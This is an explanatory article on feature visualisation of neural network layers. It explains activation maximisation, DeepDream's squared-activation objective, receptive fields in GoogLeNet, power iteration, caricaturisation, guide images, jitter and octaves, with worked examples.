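# Feature visualisation of neural network layers without class objectives

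## Background: layers, activations and changing the input instead of the weights

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what the inner parts of a trained neural network respond to. A researcher picks one part of the network, starts from an image (often random noise) and alters the pixels little by little so that the chosen part responds more strongly. The final image is evidence of what that part responds to. The target can be one of the network's output labels, such as "banana", or a layer or filter further inside, which has no such label. DeepDream, a program Google released in 2015, is the best-known offshoot of this research. It works on inner layers and can fill the sky in a photograph of clouds with birds and other animals.

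Neuroscientists had long worked in a similar way. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare this edge, the cell's preferred stimulus, to the preferred stimuli that feature visualisation looks for in artificial neurons. Researchers can inspect every connection in an artificial network, so they can calculate which change to the picture would raise the response, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to try one picture after another.

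### Layers, channels and neurons

Much of the research has used a single network, GoogLeNet, which later papers often call InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built it for that year's ImageNet challenge, a competition in recognising objects in photographs, and describe it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It won the classification task. GoogLeNet takes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the training data, which consist of 1,281,167 photographs with one label each. Dogs are overrepresented, with breeds making up 120 of the 1,000 categories, because the organisers replaced 90 older categories with breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions.

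The network turns the picture into the 1,000 outputs through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the numbers from the layer before it to calculate new ones, which it passes on. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The first layer shows how the calculation goes. It has 64 filters, and each filter is a small grid of weights covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, 147 values in all. At a given patch the layer multiplies every pixel value p by the matching weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

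a = max(0, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₄₇p₁₄₇ + b)

The result a is an activation, the number a unit in the network outputs for a given input. The filter then moves two pixels along and the calculation repeats with the same weights, until it has covered the whole picture at 112 by 112 positions.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) presents a layer's activations as a block, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the filter. A neuron is one cell of the block, meaning one filter at one position. A channel is a full slice, meaning one filter at every position. The first layer therefore has 64 channels of 12,544 neurons each. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), for instance, describes "the same neurons" running on every patch of an image, using "neuron" for what is more strictly a channel.

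Higher up, GoogLeNet consists of nine modules named 3a, 3b, 4a and so on up to 5b (also "mixed3a", "mixed4a" in later work). In feature visualisation research, each module usually counts as one layer. A module runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. Module 4a produces 192 channels from filters one position wide, 208 from filters three wide, 48 from filters five wide and 64 from a branch that first takes the maximum over small neighbourhoods. These 512 channels each cover a 14 by 14 grid, so each has 196 neurons.

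### Receptive fields

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the input picture that can affect its activation. For a first-layer neuron in GoogLeNet it is the patch of 7 by 7 pixels under the filter. A neuron in the next layer takes in several first-layer neurons, whose patches lie side by side and overlap, and so its field is wider. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width r after L layers:

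r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁, summed over l = 1 to L

Here k is the width of a layer's filter and s its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. In GoogLeNet the first layer gives 7 pixels. A pooling step (k = 3, s = 2), which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, adds 2 × 2 and brings the width to 11. A convolution three wide adds 2 × 4, a further pooling step adds another 2 × 4, and the widest filters of module 3a add 4 × 8, for a total of 59. The same arithmetic, carried on through the network, gives these figures:

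| Layer | Grid | Channels | Neurons | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 | 7 |
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 | 59 |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 | 91 |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | 171 |
| 4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 | 235 |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 | 715 |

A neuron with an input 7 pixels across cannot respond to a whole dog in an ordinary photograph, whatever its weights. From layer 4b onwards, the receptive field is wider than the picture. These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre reach the neuron by more paths than pixels at the edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the region with real effect occupies only a fraction of the theoretical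 field.

Pixels outside a neuron's receptive field have no effect on it, so feature visualisation for one neuron in 3a changes the image only inside a window 59 pixels wide. Visualising a whole channel can change the image everywhere.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Training and feature visualisation both use gradients. A gradient gives, for each number that could be adjusted, the rate at which some result would change. During training, the result is the network's error on labelled photographs and the adjustable numbers are the weights. GoogLeNet has about 6.8 million weights, based on adding up the counts in its published table. The training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over the whole collection of photographs.

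In feature visualisation the weights stay as training left them. The result of interest is an activation, or some combination of activations, and the adjustable numbers are the 150,528 colour values of a single picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, point out how close the two procedures are: the same algorithm, back-propagation, supplies the slopes in both, by working backwards through the layers from the result. Here it simply carries on until it reaches the pixels. With x for the picture, a(x) for the activation and η for a small step size, the rule is

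x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

and the program applies it again and again. This is gradient ascent on the input.

A neuron with two input pixels illustrates the update rule. Let its activation be max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂), and start with both pixels at 0.5, where the activation is 0.5. The gradient is (3, −2), so brightening the first pixel and darkening the second raises the activation. One step with η = 0.1 moves the pixels to 0.8 and 0.3, and the activation rises to 1.8. If the pixels had started at 0.1 and 0.5, the weighted sum would have been negative, so the activation and gradient would both have been zero and the rule would not have changed the pixels.

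In this toy case the gradient is the list of weights. The same holds for any active neuron in the first layer, so one can print the filter and look at it without using an optimiser. For deeper neurons, the gradient depends on which neurons below them are active for the current picture, so the program has to recompute it after every step. The optimisation may also stop at a local maximum, a picture that no small change improves although a very different picture would produce a stronger response.

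### Raising a class score and raising an inner layer

The last layer of GoogLeNet is the only one whose neurons have meanings that people chose in advance. A researcher can pick the neuron for "dumbbell" and follow its gradient to change an input image. A team at Google did this, and *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) reported that the resulting images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. It suggested that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The post gives no count of training photographs to support this guess, but the fault is easy to spot because people know that an arm is not part of a dumbbell.

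Inner layers have no such check. If the image for a channel in layer 4a shows fur and a curved edge, researchers have no definition of the channel that could show either one to be a mistake. The image is the main evidence of what the channel is for, so how researchers make it matters a great deal.

The two kinds of target also reveal different things about the network. A class score is computed after all the other layers, so an image that raises it can draw on features from any depth, and the arm on the dumbbell doesn't show where in the network the association arose. The response of 3a depends only on 3a and the few layers below it. Mordvintsev later described targeting a layer in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of deep neural networks and hallucinogenic images*: "We can make this layer fire stronger by back-propagating to the input image." A DeepDream user chooses a layer and a photograph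 without naming an object, and whatever that layer already responds to in the photograph grows stronger. The Google team found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

### From 2009 to the DeepDream code

The method began with inner units. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named it activation maximisation and tried it on small networks trained on unlabelled images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural images 12 pixels across. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient of one unit in the second or third layer. After each step they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training examples, because otherwise larger pixel values alone could increase the response. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly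 the same pattern. They took this to mean that each unit responded most strongly to one pattern, but said this might hold only for networks like theirs.

In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier with 1,000 ImageNet categories. They noted that labels made the task simpler because they knew which output neuron belonged to which class. Starting from a blank picture, they produced images that showed recognisable parts of the chosen objects, often repeated several times.

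DeepDream came out of an experiment that Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, ran one night in May 2015. He told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he had been trying to sharpen a real photograph by making a network add detail to it. Details did appear, "but not the ones I expected". Miller, in *DeepDream*, dates the night to 18 May, but one of the early images that Bailey published is dated 16 May, so the exact day is uncertain. Miller also credits Mordvintsev with the idea of holding the connections fixed and changing the image, but Erhan and colleagues had already done this in 2009. The new experiment differed from the work of 2009 and 2013 in its target, which was a whole layer instead of one unit or class, and in its starting point, which was a photograph instead of noise or a blank image.

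Google published the results on 18 June 2015, in the same post as the dumbbells. That month, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) presented an open-source tool for making such images at every layer of a network, with new restraints that made the images easier to recognise. On 1 July Google released its own code, which let users supply a picture, choose which layers to enhance and plug in other trained networks (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, *DeepDream*, 2015). The images were all over social media for about a month, and artists such as Mario Klingemann began using the code and trained their own networks for it.

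Researchers still use the rule from 2009. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies it to neurons and channels in nearly its original form. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also starts from activation maximisation. It focuses on a better way of keeping the images natural, on the grounds that hand-designed restraints can introduce their own biases.

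### Feature visualisation and attribution

A channel that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Nguyen and colleagues use this example to show why real photographs can leave it unclear what a channel detects. Attribution works out which parts of the photograph caused the response. Feature visualisation creates a new image that activates the channel as strongly as possible, to see whether feathers or bark appear in it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) makes this distinction and warns that some earlier papers used the name "feature visualization" for attribution.

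Attribution and feature visualisation are easy to confuse because both can use the gradient with respect to the input. Simonyan and colleagues introduced a standard form of attribution, the saliency map, in the same paper as their class images. They computed the gradient of a class score for a given photograph once, took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the results as a map. Large values mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. This process leaves the photograph unchanged, whereas feature visualisation adds the gradient to the image and repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

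Attribution can also start from a channel in the middle of the network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates a neuron's effect on a class score as its activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with that activation. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, this calculation can identify a channel that contributed heavily to the label, but it gives only the channel's number. A feature visualisation of the channel can then suggest that it responds to floppy ears.

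## What is maximised: a neuron, a channel or a whole layer

Gradient ascent increases a single number, but layer 4a of GoogLeNet outputs 100,352 numbers. Visualising the layer therefore starts with choosing an objective, usually written J, which is a formula that turns these outputs into one number.

Whatever J is, the chain rule of calculus gives its gradient with respect to the picture x as

∂J/∂x = Σ wᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x, summed over all neurons i in the layer

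where wᵢ is the rate at which J rises with the activation aᵢ. Each ∂aᵢ/∂x is a change to the picture that would raise one neuron. The objective decides only how much weight each of these changes gets. These are the weights for the common objectives:

| Target | Objective J | Weight wᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | its activation | 1 for that neuron, 0 for the others |
| Channel | sum of the channel's activations | 1 inside the channel, 0 outside |
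| Direction | Σ dᵢaᵢ | dᵢ, fixed in advance |
| Whole layer, squared | ½ Σ aᵢ² | aᵢ, the current activation |
| Whole layer, mean of N neurons | (1/N) Σ aᵢ | 1/N for every neuron |
| Class logit zₖ | zₖ | ∂zₖ/∂aᵢ, which depends on the layers above |

### Neurons, channels and directions

The neuron objective changes the image only inside that neuron's receptive field. The channel objective adds up one filter's response at every position, so the image tends to fill with copies of the pattern that filter responds to. *Feature Visualization* used the channel objective for most of its images.

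A researcher can also maximise the summed activation of any other set of neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) identifies the neurons that contribute to a particular prediction, then maximises the plain sum of their activations to get one image for the whole group. *SALVE* (2025) maximises the activation of one feature of a sparse autoencoder, minus penalties for large pixel values and for differences between neighbouring pixels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent a layer's activations using a few active features out of many.

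A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + …, and the weights can be negative. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) fitted directions to human concepts, including knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies. It then adjusted a random image to maximise the response along each direction. The resulting patterns resembled the concepts, which the paper took as visual confirmation that the directions had captured them. This is fairly weak evidence, since the people judging the resemblance knew what to look for.

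The weighted sum has a weakness as a measure of direction. Suppose the target is "the first of two neurons and not the other", or d = (1, 0). Activations of (3, 0) and (3, 3) both score 3, although the (3, 3) image excites the unwanted neuron just as much. Cosine similarity, which measures only the angle between the activations and the target, would tell them apart, but it would also give full marks to a feeble response of (0.01, 0). Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, use an objective from earlier visualisation work that multiplies the two measures:

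J = (a · d) × cos(a, d)ᵖ

With their setting of p = 4, activations of (3, 0) score 3, (3, 3) scores 0.75 and (0.01, 0) scores 0.01.

For comparison, the usual class objective is a logit, the raw score that a classifier gives to one category. A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and a researcher could maximise the probability instead. But a probability can rise without any more evidence for the class. If two categories have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second logit to −1 raises that probability to 95%, even though the first logit is still 2. *Feature Visualization* found that maximising logits gave better-looking images. It mentions this standard explanation, but also suggests that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

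### The layer objective

The objective associated with DeepDream is the sum of squared activations over a whole layer. A factor of one half makes the derivative tidier:

J(x) = ½ ‖a(x)‖² = ½ Σ aᵢ(x)²

The derivative of ½a² is a, so the chain rule gives

∂J/∂x = Σ aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x

Each neuron's gradient is weighted by its current activation. If two neurons have equally steep gradients, one that outputs 10 contributes twenty times as much to the change in the picture as one that outputs 0.5. A neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing. Neurons whose activations rise during one step have larger weights in the next, so they contribute more.

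Mordvintsev and colleagues summed up the same idea in 2015 as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" They described a feedback loop in which a cloud that looks a little like a bird becomes more like one, which strengthens the response to birds on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears. The more strongly the photograph activates a neuron, the more weight that neuron gets in the maximisation.

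An inactive neuron can start to contribute later if the changes that active neurons make to the picture raise its weighted sum above zero. Squaring also ignores the sign of an activation. If a program reads a layer before the step that replaces negative weighted sums with zero, a neuron at −3 counts as much as one at 3, and gradient ascent drives it further below zero.

Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a hosted copy of the notebook Google released in July 2015, runs the picture forward to the chosen layer and then backward to the pixels. Between the two passes, one line of code implements the entire objective by copying the layer's activations into the weights wᵢ that back-propagation starts from.

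### Squares, norms and means

The notebook's own text describes the goal slightly differently, as maximising the L2 norm of the activations. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, and its gradient is

∂‖a‖/∂x = (1/‖a‖) Σ aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x

This is the gradient of the squared objective divided by ‖a‖, a positive number, so the two gradients differ only in length. The notebook divides the gradient by the average size of its entries before changing the picture, which removes this difference. The norm in the text and the half-square in the code therefore give the same step.

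For example, suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs doubles the first input and copies the second. When both inputs are 1, the activations are 2 and 1. The gradient of the half-square is then (4, 1), and the gradient of the norm is (1.79, 0.45). Dividing each gradient by its average entry, 2.5 and 1.12 respectively, gives (1.6, 0.4) in both cases.

The equivalence holds for a single layer. With several layers, the sum of the norms and the sum of their squares balance the layers differently, and so give different directions, because each layer has its own norm.

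Later versions of DeepDream do not all use the squared objective. The *DeepDream* tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's programming library for neural networks, takes the mean activation of each chosen layer and adds the means together. It uses two layers of InceptionV3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and takes means so that a large layer doesn't outweigh a small one. The gradient for one layer is

∂J/∂x = (1/N) Σ ∂aᵢ/∂x

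The mean gives every active neuron the same weight, whether the photograph makes it output 0.5 or 10. Silent neurons still don't contribute, but only because their own gradients are zero. Dividing by the size of the gradient does not remove the difference between the two objectives, because their gradients point in different directions.

The version for Keras, another programming library, keeps the squares. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016) adds up the mean squared activations of four layers, with weights from 1.0 for the shallowest to 2.5 for the deepest, and leaves out positions near the border. In the run shown with the code, which starts from a photograph of the sky, the total rises from 0.45 to 5.69 over the first 20 steps. Since these are squares, the typical activation grew by a factor of roughly three and a half.

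### Why a layer cannot raise everything

When the objective is a whole layer, features with opposite gradients cancel each other out, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. In *Feature Visualization II*, the blogger blbadger uses this to explain why the resulting image is not simply a jumble of every feature in the layer. In blbadger's example, one feature has the gradient (1, −1, −1, 1) over four pixels and another has (−1, 1, 1, −1). These add up to zero, so the image does not change.

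blbadger maximised the plain sum of all 768 channels in one InceptionV3 layer and tracked the average activation of each channel. Many of them did not change even after a full run at three image sizes. blbadger describes the outcome as a kind of average over the layer's features, which would favour shapes that were common in the training photographs.

The squared objective instead weights each feature's gradient by its activation. If the two opposed features have activations of 3 and 1, the total gradient is (2, −2, −2, 2). The feature that was already stronger in the photograph therefore increases, and the weaker one decreases. The gradients cancel completely only when the two activations are exactly equal.

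Hamblin and colleagues measured how much pairs of neurons in GoogLeNet conflict. For each pair, they set 60 target directions covering every mixture of high and low activation, and tried to optimise an image for each direction from five random starts. In one early layer, two neurons that responded to gratings in opposite orientations were very hard to activate together. Other pairs that rarely fired together on photographs were not hard to activate together in optimised images. Pairs whose activations were uncorrelated on photographs also varied. In one pair, raising either neuron's activation lowered the other's, while in another both could reach high values with little trade-off. How often two features occur together in photographs therefore does not reliably predict whether one image can contain both.

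### A worked example with two units

The layer that doubles one input and copies the other also shows how quickly the objectives drift apart. Call its two outputs the doubling unit and the copying unit:

a₁ = 2x₁ and a₂ = x₂

The squared objective is ½(4x₁² + x₂²), with the gradient (4x₁, x₂). With a fixed step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x₁ by 1.4 and x₂ by 1.1. The plain sum, 2x₁ + x₂, has the constant gradient (2, 1), so each step adds 0.2 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂. Starting from inputs of (1, 1), the activations develop as follows:

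| Step | Squared: doubling, copying | Ratio | Sum: doubling, copying | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0, 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8, 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.4, 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10.8, 1.6 | 6.7 | 4.0, 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 57.9, 2.6 | 22.3 | 6.0, 2.0 | 3.0 |

Under the squared objective, growth is exponential and the ratio increases by 27% at every step without limit. Under the sum, growth is steady and the ratio can never pass 4. The mean would behave like the sum with half the step size. In practice, a cap on pixel values stops the growth, but the stronger unit may already dominate the picture by then.

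Each step on the squared objective favours the units that are already active, but over many steps the units with the largest weights can overtake units that started out much more active. Suppose the inputs start at (0.1, 1), so that the doubling unit's activation is 0.2 and the copying unit's is 1. The doubling unit grows by 40% a step and the copying unit by 10%, so after seven steps the doubling unit is ahead, at 2.11 against 1.95. "More of what you see" therefore describes a single step better than a long run.

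Under the plain sum, the doubling unit overtakes even sooner, after three steps, because a weak start doesn't slow it down. The squared objective holds the unit back permanently only if it starts at exactly zero (x₁ = 0), because its weight is then zero at every step. The sum would still raise it from the first step.

### Power iteration and recurring patterns

The race between the two units is a case of power iteration, a standard way of finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Any linear layer multiplies the picture by a matrix of weights W, so that a = Wx. The squared objective then has the gradient WᵀWx, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and the update becomes

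x ← x + ηWᵀWx = (I + ηWᵀW)x

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a picture unchanged. Every step multiplies the picture by the same matrix.

Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, explains the effect of such repetition geometrically. A matrix with two inputs turns the circle of all inputs of length one into an ellipse. The input that lands on the ellipse's long axis is the top singular vector, and its new length is the top singular value, σ₁. In the example, the ellipse has half-axes of 2 and 1, and the top singular vector is (1, 0), the doubled input alone. Agron also shows that WᵀW only rescales each singular vector, by the square of its singular value, so one can split any starting picture into singular vectors and follow each separately. Every step multiplies the part along the i-th vector by 1 + ησᵢ², which gives the 1.4 and 1.1 of the example. The part with the largest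 singular value eventually dominates the picture, unless it was absent at the start.

Textbook power iteration multiplies by WᵀW alone and then rescales the result to length one. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient ascent on the norm is closely related to power iteration and in some cases identical. The two methods differ mostly in speed. In the example, power iteration would quadruple the ratio at every step, while gradient ascent with step size 0.1 increases it by 27%. Both are slow when the two largest singular values are close together.

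This may explain why DeepDream keeps producing the same patterns. In one of the notebook's demonstrations, the program zooms in on each finished image by 5% and uses the result as the next starting image, repeating this a hundred times. The notebook starts with a photograph of clouds, but reports that the original becomes irrelevant after some rounds and that random noise would work as well. Some patterns appear more often than others, which the notebook calls "suggestive of basins of attraction". A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end. In a linear layer, almost every starting point would lead to the top singular vector (or its negative).

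One problem with taking this as the full explanation is that patterns also recur without the squares. blbadger used the plain sum on GoogLeNet, starting from images optimised for categories such as stoplights and volcanoes. Maximising layer 4a added animal eyes and fur, and 4b tended to add animal faces, whatever the starting image. The plain sum does not perform power iteration, but in a linear layer its gradient is the same for every image, so it also pushes all starting images towards one pattern, usually a different one from the one the squares produce. Recurring patterns are therefore expected with either objective.

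The other problem is that GoogLeNet's layers are not linear. The picture affects which lower neurons are active, and it also affects the Jacobian, the matrix that relates small changes in the picture to changes in the layer. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) applies the power method to the Jacobian of a hidden layer to find the small change that disturbs the layer most. That works because the Jacobian stays nearly fixed over a small change. DeepDream makes large changes, so the matrix it multiplies by at step 50 may be very different from the one at step 1. The constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums also prevent an exact equivalence.

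Two units are again enough to show the consequence:

a₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂) and a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Which unit grows depends on the starting point, even though a₁ has weights twice as large as those of a₂. In a linear layer, the larger weights would determine the result. From (1, 0.5), a₁ is active and grows while a₂ stays inactive. From (0.5, 1), a₂ is active, and each step increases it by moving x₁ and x₂ further apart, so a₁ stays inactive however long the program runs.

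There are now two basins of attraction instead of one, and the starting image determines which one the optimisation reaches. A deep layer can have many such basins. This fits blbadger's results for layer 4c, where the outcome varied more with the starting image than in the layers below. A stoplight gained bridges, doors and trees, while a volcano gained animal faces and clouds. It also allows for the Google team's observations that horizons tend to fill with towers and leaves with insects, but that some patterns still recur across different images.

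### Caricaturisation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, give this kind of amplification a name of its own, caricaturisation. The name helps because "deep dream" has several meanings in the literature. They note that some people use it for activation maximisation of a single component, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* uses it for images made from noise along one direction. A caricature starts from a photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to in it. In the notation used here, they maximise

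J(x) = Σ tᵢaᵢ(x) / Σ tᵢ², with tᵢ = max(0, aᵢ(x₀))

together with penalties that keep the pixel values and the differences between neighbouring pixels moderate. The targets tᵢ are the positive activations of the original photograph, and negative ones count as zero. Dividing by the sum of their squares makes the score exactly 1 for the untouched photograph, whatever the layer or network, which makes it easier to balance the score against the penalties. If t is instead 1 for one component and 0 for all the others, the formula becomes ordinary activation maximisation, with a different number to divide by.

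Mahendran and Vedaldi say that Google's work inspired the caricature method, but its objective differs slightly from DeepDream's. Without the penalties, both give the same direction for the first step, when the current picture is still the original. DeepDream then updates its weights to the new activations, while the caricature keeps those of the original photograph. In the linear example with inputs of (1, 1), the caricature's weights stay at (2, 1). Leaving out the division, ten steps of 0.1 bring the activations to 10 and 2, a ratio of 5, compared with 22 for DeepDream and 3 for the plain sum. From (0.1, 1), the doubling unit never catches up with the other unit. The caricature therefore stays closer than DeepDream to the balance of the photograph and avoids the runaway growth.

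They made caricatures of a photograph of a red fox from each layer of VGG-M, a network with eight layers of weights. The first layer only made the colours more saturated. The second brought out long, straight structures, the fourth round ones, and the fifth the head of the fox. The last three layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole grid of the layer below, produced mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background where the photograph had none. The weights in this objective stay fixed, so an objective evidently does not need weights that grow with the activations to produce objects absent from the photograph. Fixed weights preserve the balance between neurons but do not control where a feature appears in the picture, and neurons in the last three layers no longer have separate positions.

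### Steering with a guide image

The weights can also come from another picture. Google's notebook includes this option to add variety, because the basic method tends to repeat certain patterns. The user supplies a guide image, such as a photograph of flowers, and the program runs it through the network once and stores its activations at the chosen layer. The notebook's example uses layer 3b, where each position has 480 activations, one per channel.

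At each step, the program takes the list a(p) at every position p of the current picture and multiplies it entry by entry with the list g(q) at every position q of the guide. The sum of the products is the dot product, which is large when both lists are high in the same channels. For each p the program keeps the guide position with the largest dot product, so the objective is

J(x) = Σₚ max over q of a(p) · g(q)

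The weights at position p are then the activations of the best-matching guide position. A patch of cloud with a faint curve might match the edge of a petal best, and the next step would strengthen every channel that the petal edge activated, in proportion to that activation. The program repeats the matching after each step, so a patch can match a different part of the guide as the patch changes. The match can be anywhere in the guide, so a flower in one corner can influence the whole sky.

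The program does not adjust for the overall strength of each list of activations, so it is more likely to choose strongly active parts of the guide. Suppose a position in the picture has activations of (2, 1), and the guide contains (3, 0) and (0, 7). The dot products are 6 and 7, so the program chooses (0, 7) and raises only the channel that was weaker in the picture. Unlike the ordinary layer objective, the guide objective can raise a feature that the picture barely contains, although the neurons for that feature must still be active enough to have a gradient.

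The guide objective rewards ever stronger activations along the guide's list. Feature inversion also takes its target from a second picture, but its objective is to match the target's activations, not exceed them. blbadger steers dreams by adding the gradient of a class score to that of the layer, which gave recognisable objects only with some blurring. The guide image needs no class label, so Jovian's notebook can use it to change the style of a dream without retraining the network on different photographs.

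## The DeepDream procedure, step by step

The objective gives the direction in which a picture should change. Two short functions in Google's 2015 notebook use that direction to produce a finished image. One takes a single step of gradient ascent, and the other repeats the step at several image sizes. Google archived its repository for the code on 22 December 2023, so the original no longer changes. The settings below come from Jovian's copy.

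### A single step

By default the program works on layer 4c of GoogLeNet. Each step runs as follows:

1. Pick two random whole numbers from −32 to 32 and shift the picture by that many pixels sideways and up or down. Pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
2. Run the picture forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Copy the layer's activations into the starting values for back-propagation.
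4. Run backward to the pixels to get the gradient g.
5. Add 1.5 × g / mean(|g|) to the picture.
6. Undo the shift.
7. Clip every colour value to the range from 0 to 255.

The procedure shifts the picture randomly because the neurons sit on a grid. Neighbouring neurons in 4c are 16 pixels apart in the picture, since four of the operations below them move two positions at a time. *Feature Visualization* shows that each such operation leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, so some pixels change more than others merely because of their place on the grid.

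Suppose the grid adds 2 to the pixels at even positions in a row at each step, and nothing to those at odd positions. After ten steps without shifts, the even pixels have risen by 20 and the odd ones have not changed, which leaves stripes. With random shifts, each pixel is at an even position about half the time, so all of them rise by about 10. A real edge in the photograph moves with the shift, so its part of the gradient falls on the same pixels every time and adds up.

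Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted the shift, which they call jitter, and found that it generally made their images crisper, especially in activation maximisation. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) also got crisp, high-resolution images with it, but the colours were still unnatural and fragments of objects still repeated without forming a coherent whole. Both methods used a canvas larger than the network's input and cropped a random window from it. Google's code instead wraps the picture around, which keeps its size constant but puts the left edge of the photograph next to the right edge.

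If the program did not undo the shift, ten steps would typically move the picture about 60 pixels sideways, and the new detail would no longer line up with the photograph.

Dividing by the average gradient lets the same step size work for every layer and network. A comment in a second notebook, which Mordvintsev wrote in 2016 and izgzhen (2018) reposted as *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, gives this reason for a similar division. Before clipping, colour values change by an average of exactly 1.5 levels out of 255, whatever the size of the raw gradient. Individual values can change much more. If only a tenth of them had nonzero gradients, those would change by 15 levels on average. The division also prevents the exponential growth seen in the two-unit example, which had a fixed step size. The stronger unit still pulls ahead, but every step changes the picture by the same average amount.

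Clipping keeps the program from raising activations with colours that no screen can show. The network's input has the average colour of the training photographs subtracted, so the clipping limits are shifted by the same amount. For blue, the average is 104, so the limits are −104 and 151. If a user switches clipping off, the notebook rescales the contrast before displaying the picture.

### Octaves

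A run at a single image size tends to produce patterns that are all about equally large. The second function therefore works through four image sizes, which the notebook calls octaves. The notebook's photograph of a cloudy sky is 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high, and the function divides the width by 1.4 three times to get about 731, 522 and 373 pixels. It runs ten steps at each size, from smallest to largest. The 40 steps take about as much computation as 19 steps at full size, because the smaller images have fewer pixels.

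A trained filter responds to patterns of a certain size in pixels, whatever the size of the picture around them. If a channel responds best to dog faces 100 pixels across, it will favour faces of that size at every octave. Those that form early grow when the program enlarges them:

| Picture width when the face forms | Share of the width | Face width in the finished picture |
|---|---|---|
| 373 | 27% | 275 |
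| 522 | 19% | 196 |
| 731 | 14% | 140 |
| 1,024 | 10% | 100 |

The finished picture can therefore contain large and small faces, and small ones inside large ones, even though the channel favours only one size. The smallest octave also lets the network respond to the broad layout of the scene, because the receptive field of a neuron in 4c is 299 pixels wide, which is 80% of the width of the smallest picture but only 29% of the largest.

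Between octaves, the program enlarges only what it has added. Let p be the photograph at the current size, d the detail from the size before, and U the operation that enlarges a picture by interpolating between pixels. The next octave then starts from

x = p + U(d)

and after ten steps the program subtracts p again to get the new detail. For example, if a patch of sky has a brightness of 180 at the smallest size and the steps raise it to 200, the detail is 20. If the same patch has a brightness of 183 in the next larger photograph, the next octave starts from 203. The photograph itself is sharp at every size, because the program shrinks it from the original and never enlarges it.

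In the log printed with fchollet's Keras version, the objective climbs to 5.69 at the smallest of three sizes, then drops to 1.11 when the program enlarges the picture by a factor of 1.4. It climbs to 8.30 at the middle size and drops to 1.27 after the second enlargement. Each enlargement therefore removes most of the response, and the steps at the new size have to build it up again. The two likely causes are that the patterns have become too large for the filters and that interpolation has blurred them, but the log doesn't show how much each contributes.

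### Starting from a photograph or from noise

With the default settings, the photograph remains recognisable. Forty steps of 1.5 levels can change colour values by an average of at most 60 levels out of 255, and by less where successive steps change a value in opposite directions. The program also adds the detail to a fresh copy of the photograph at each octave.

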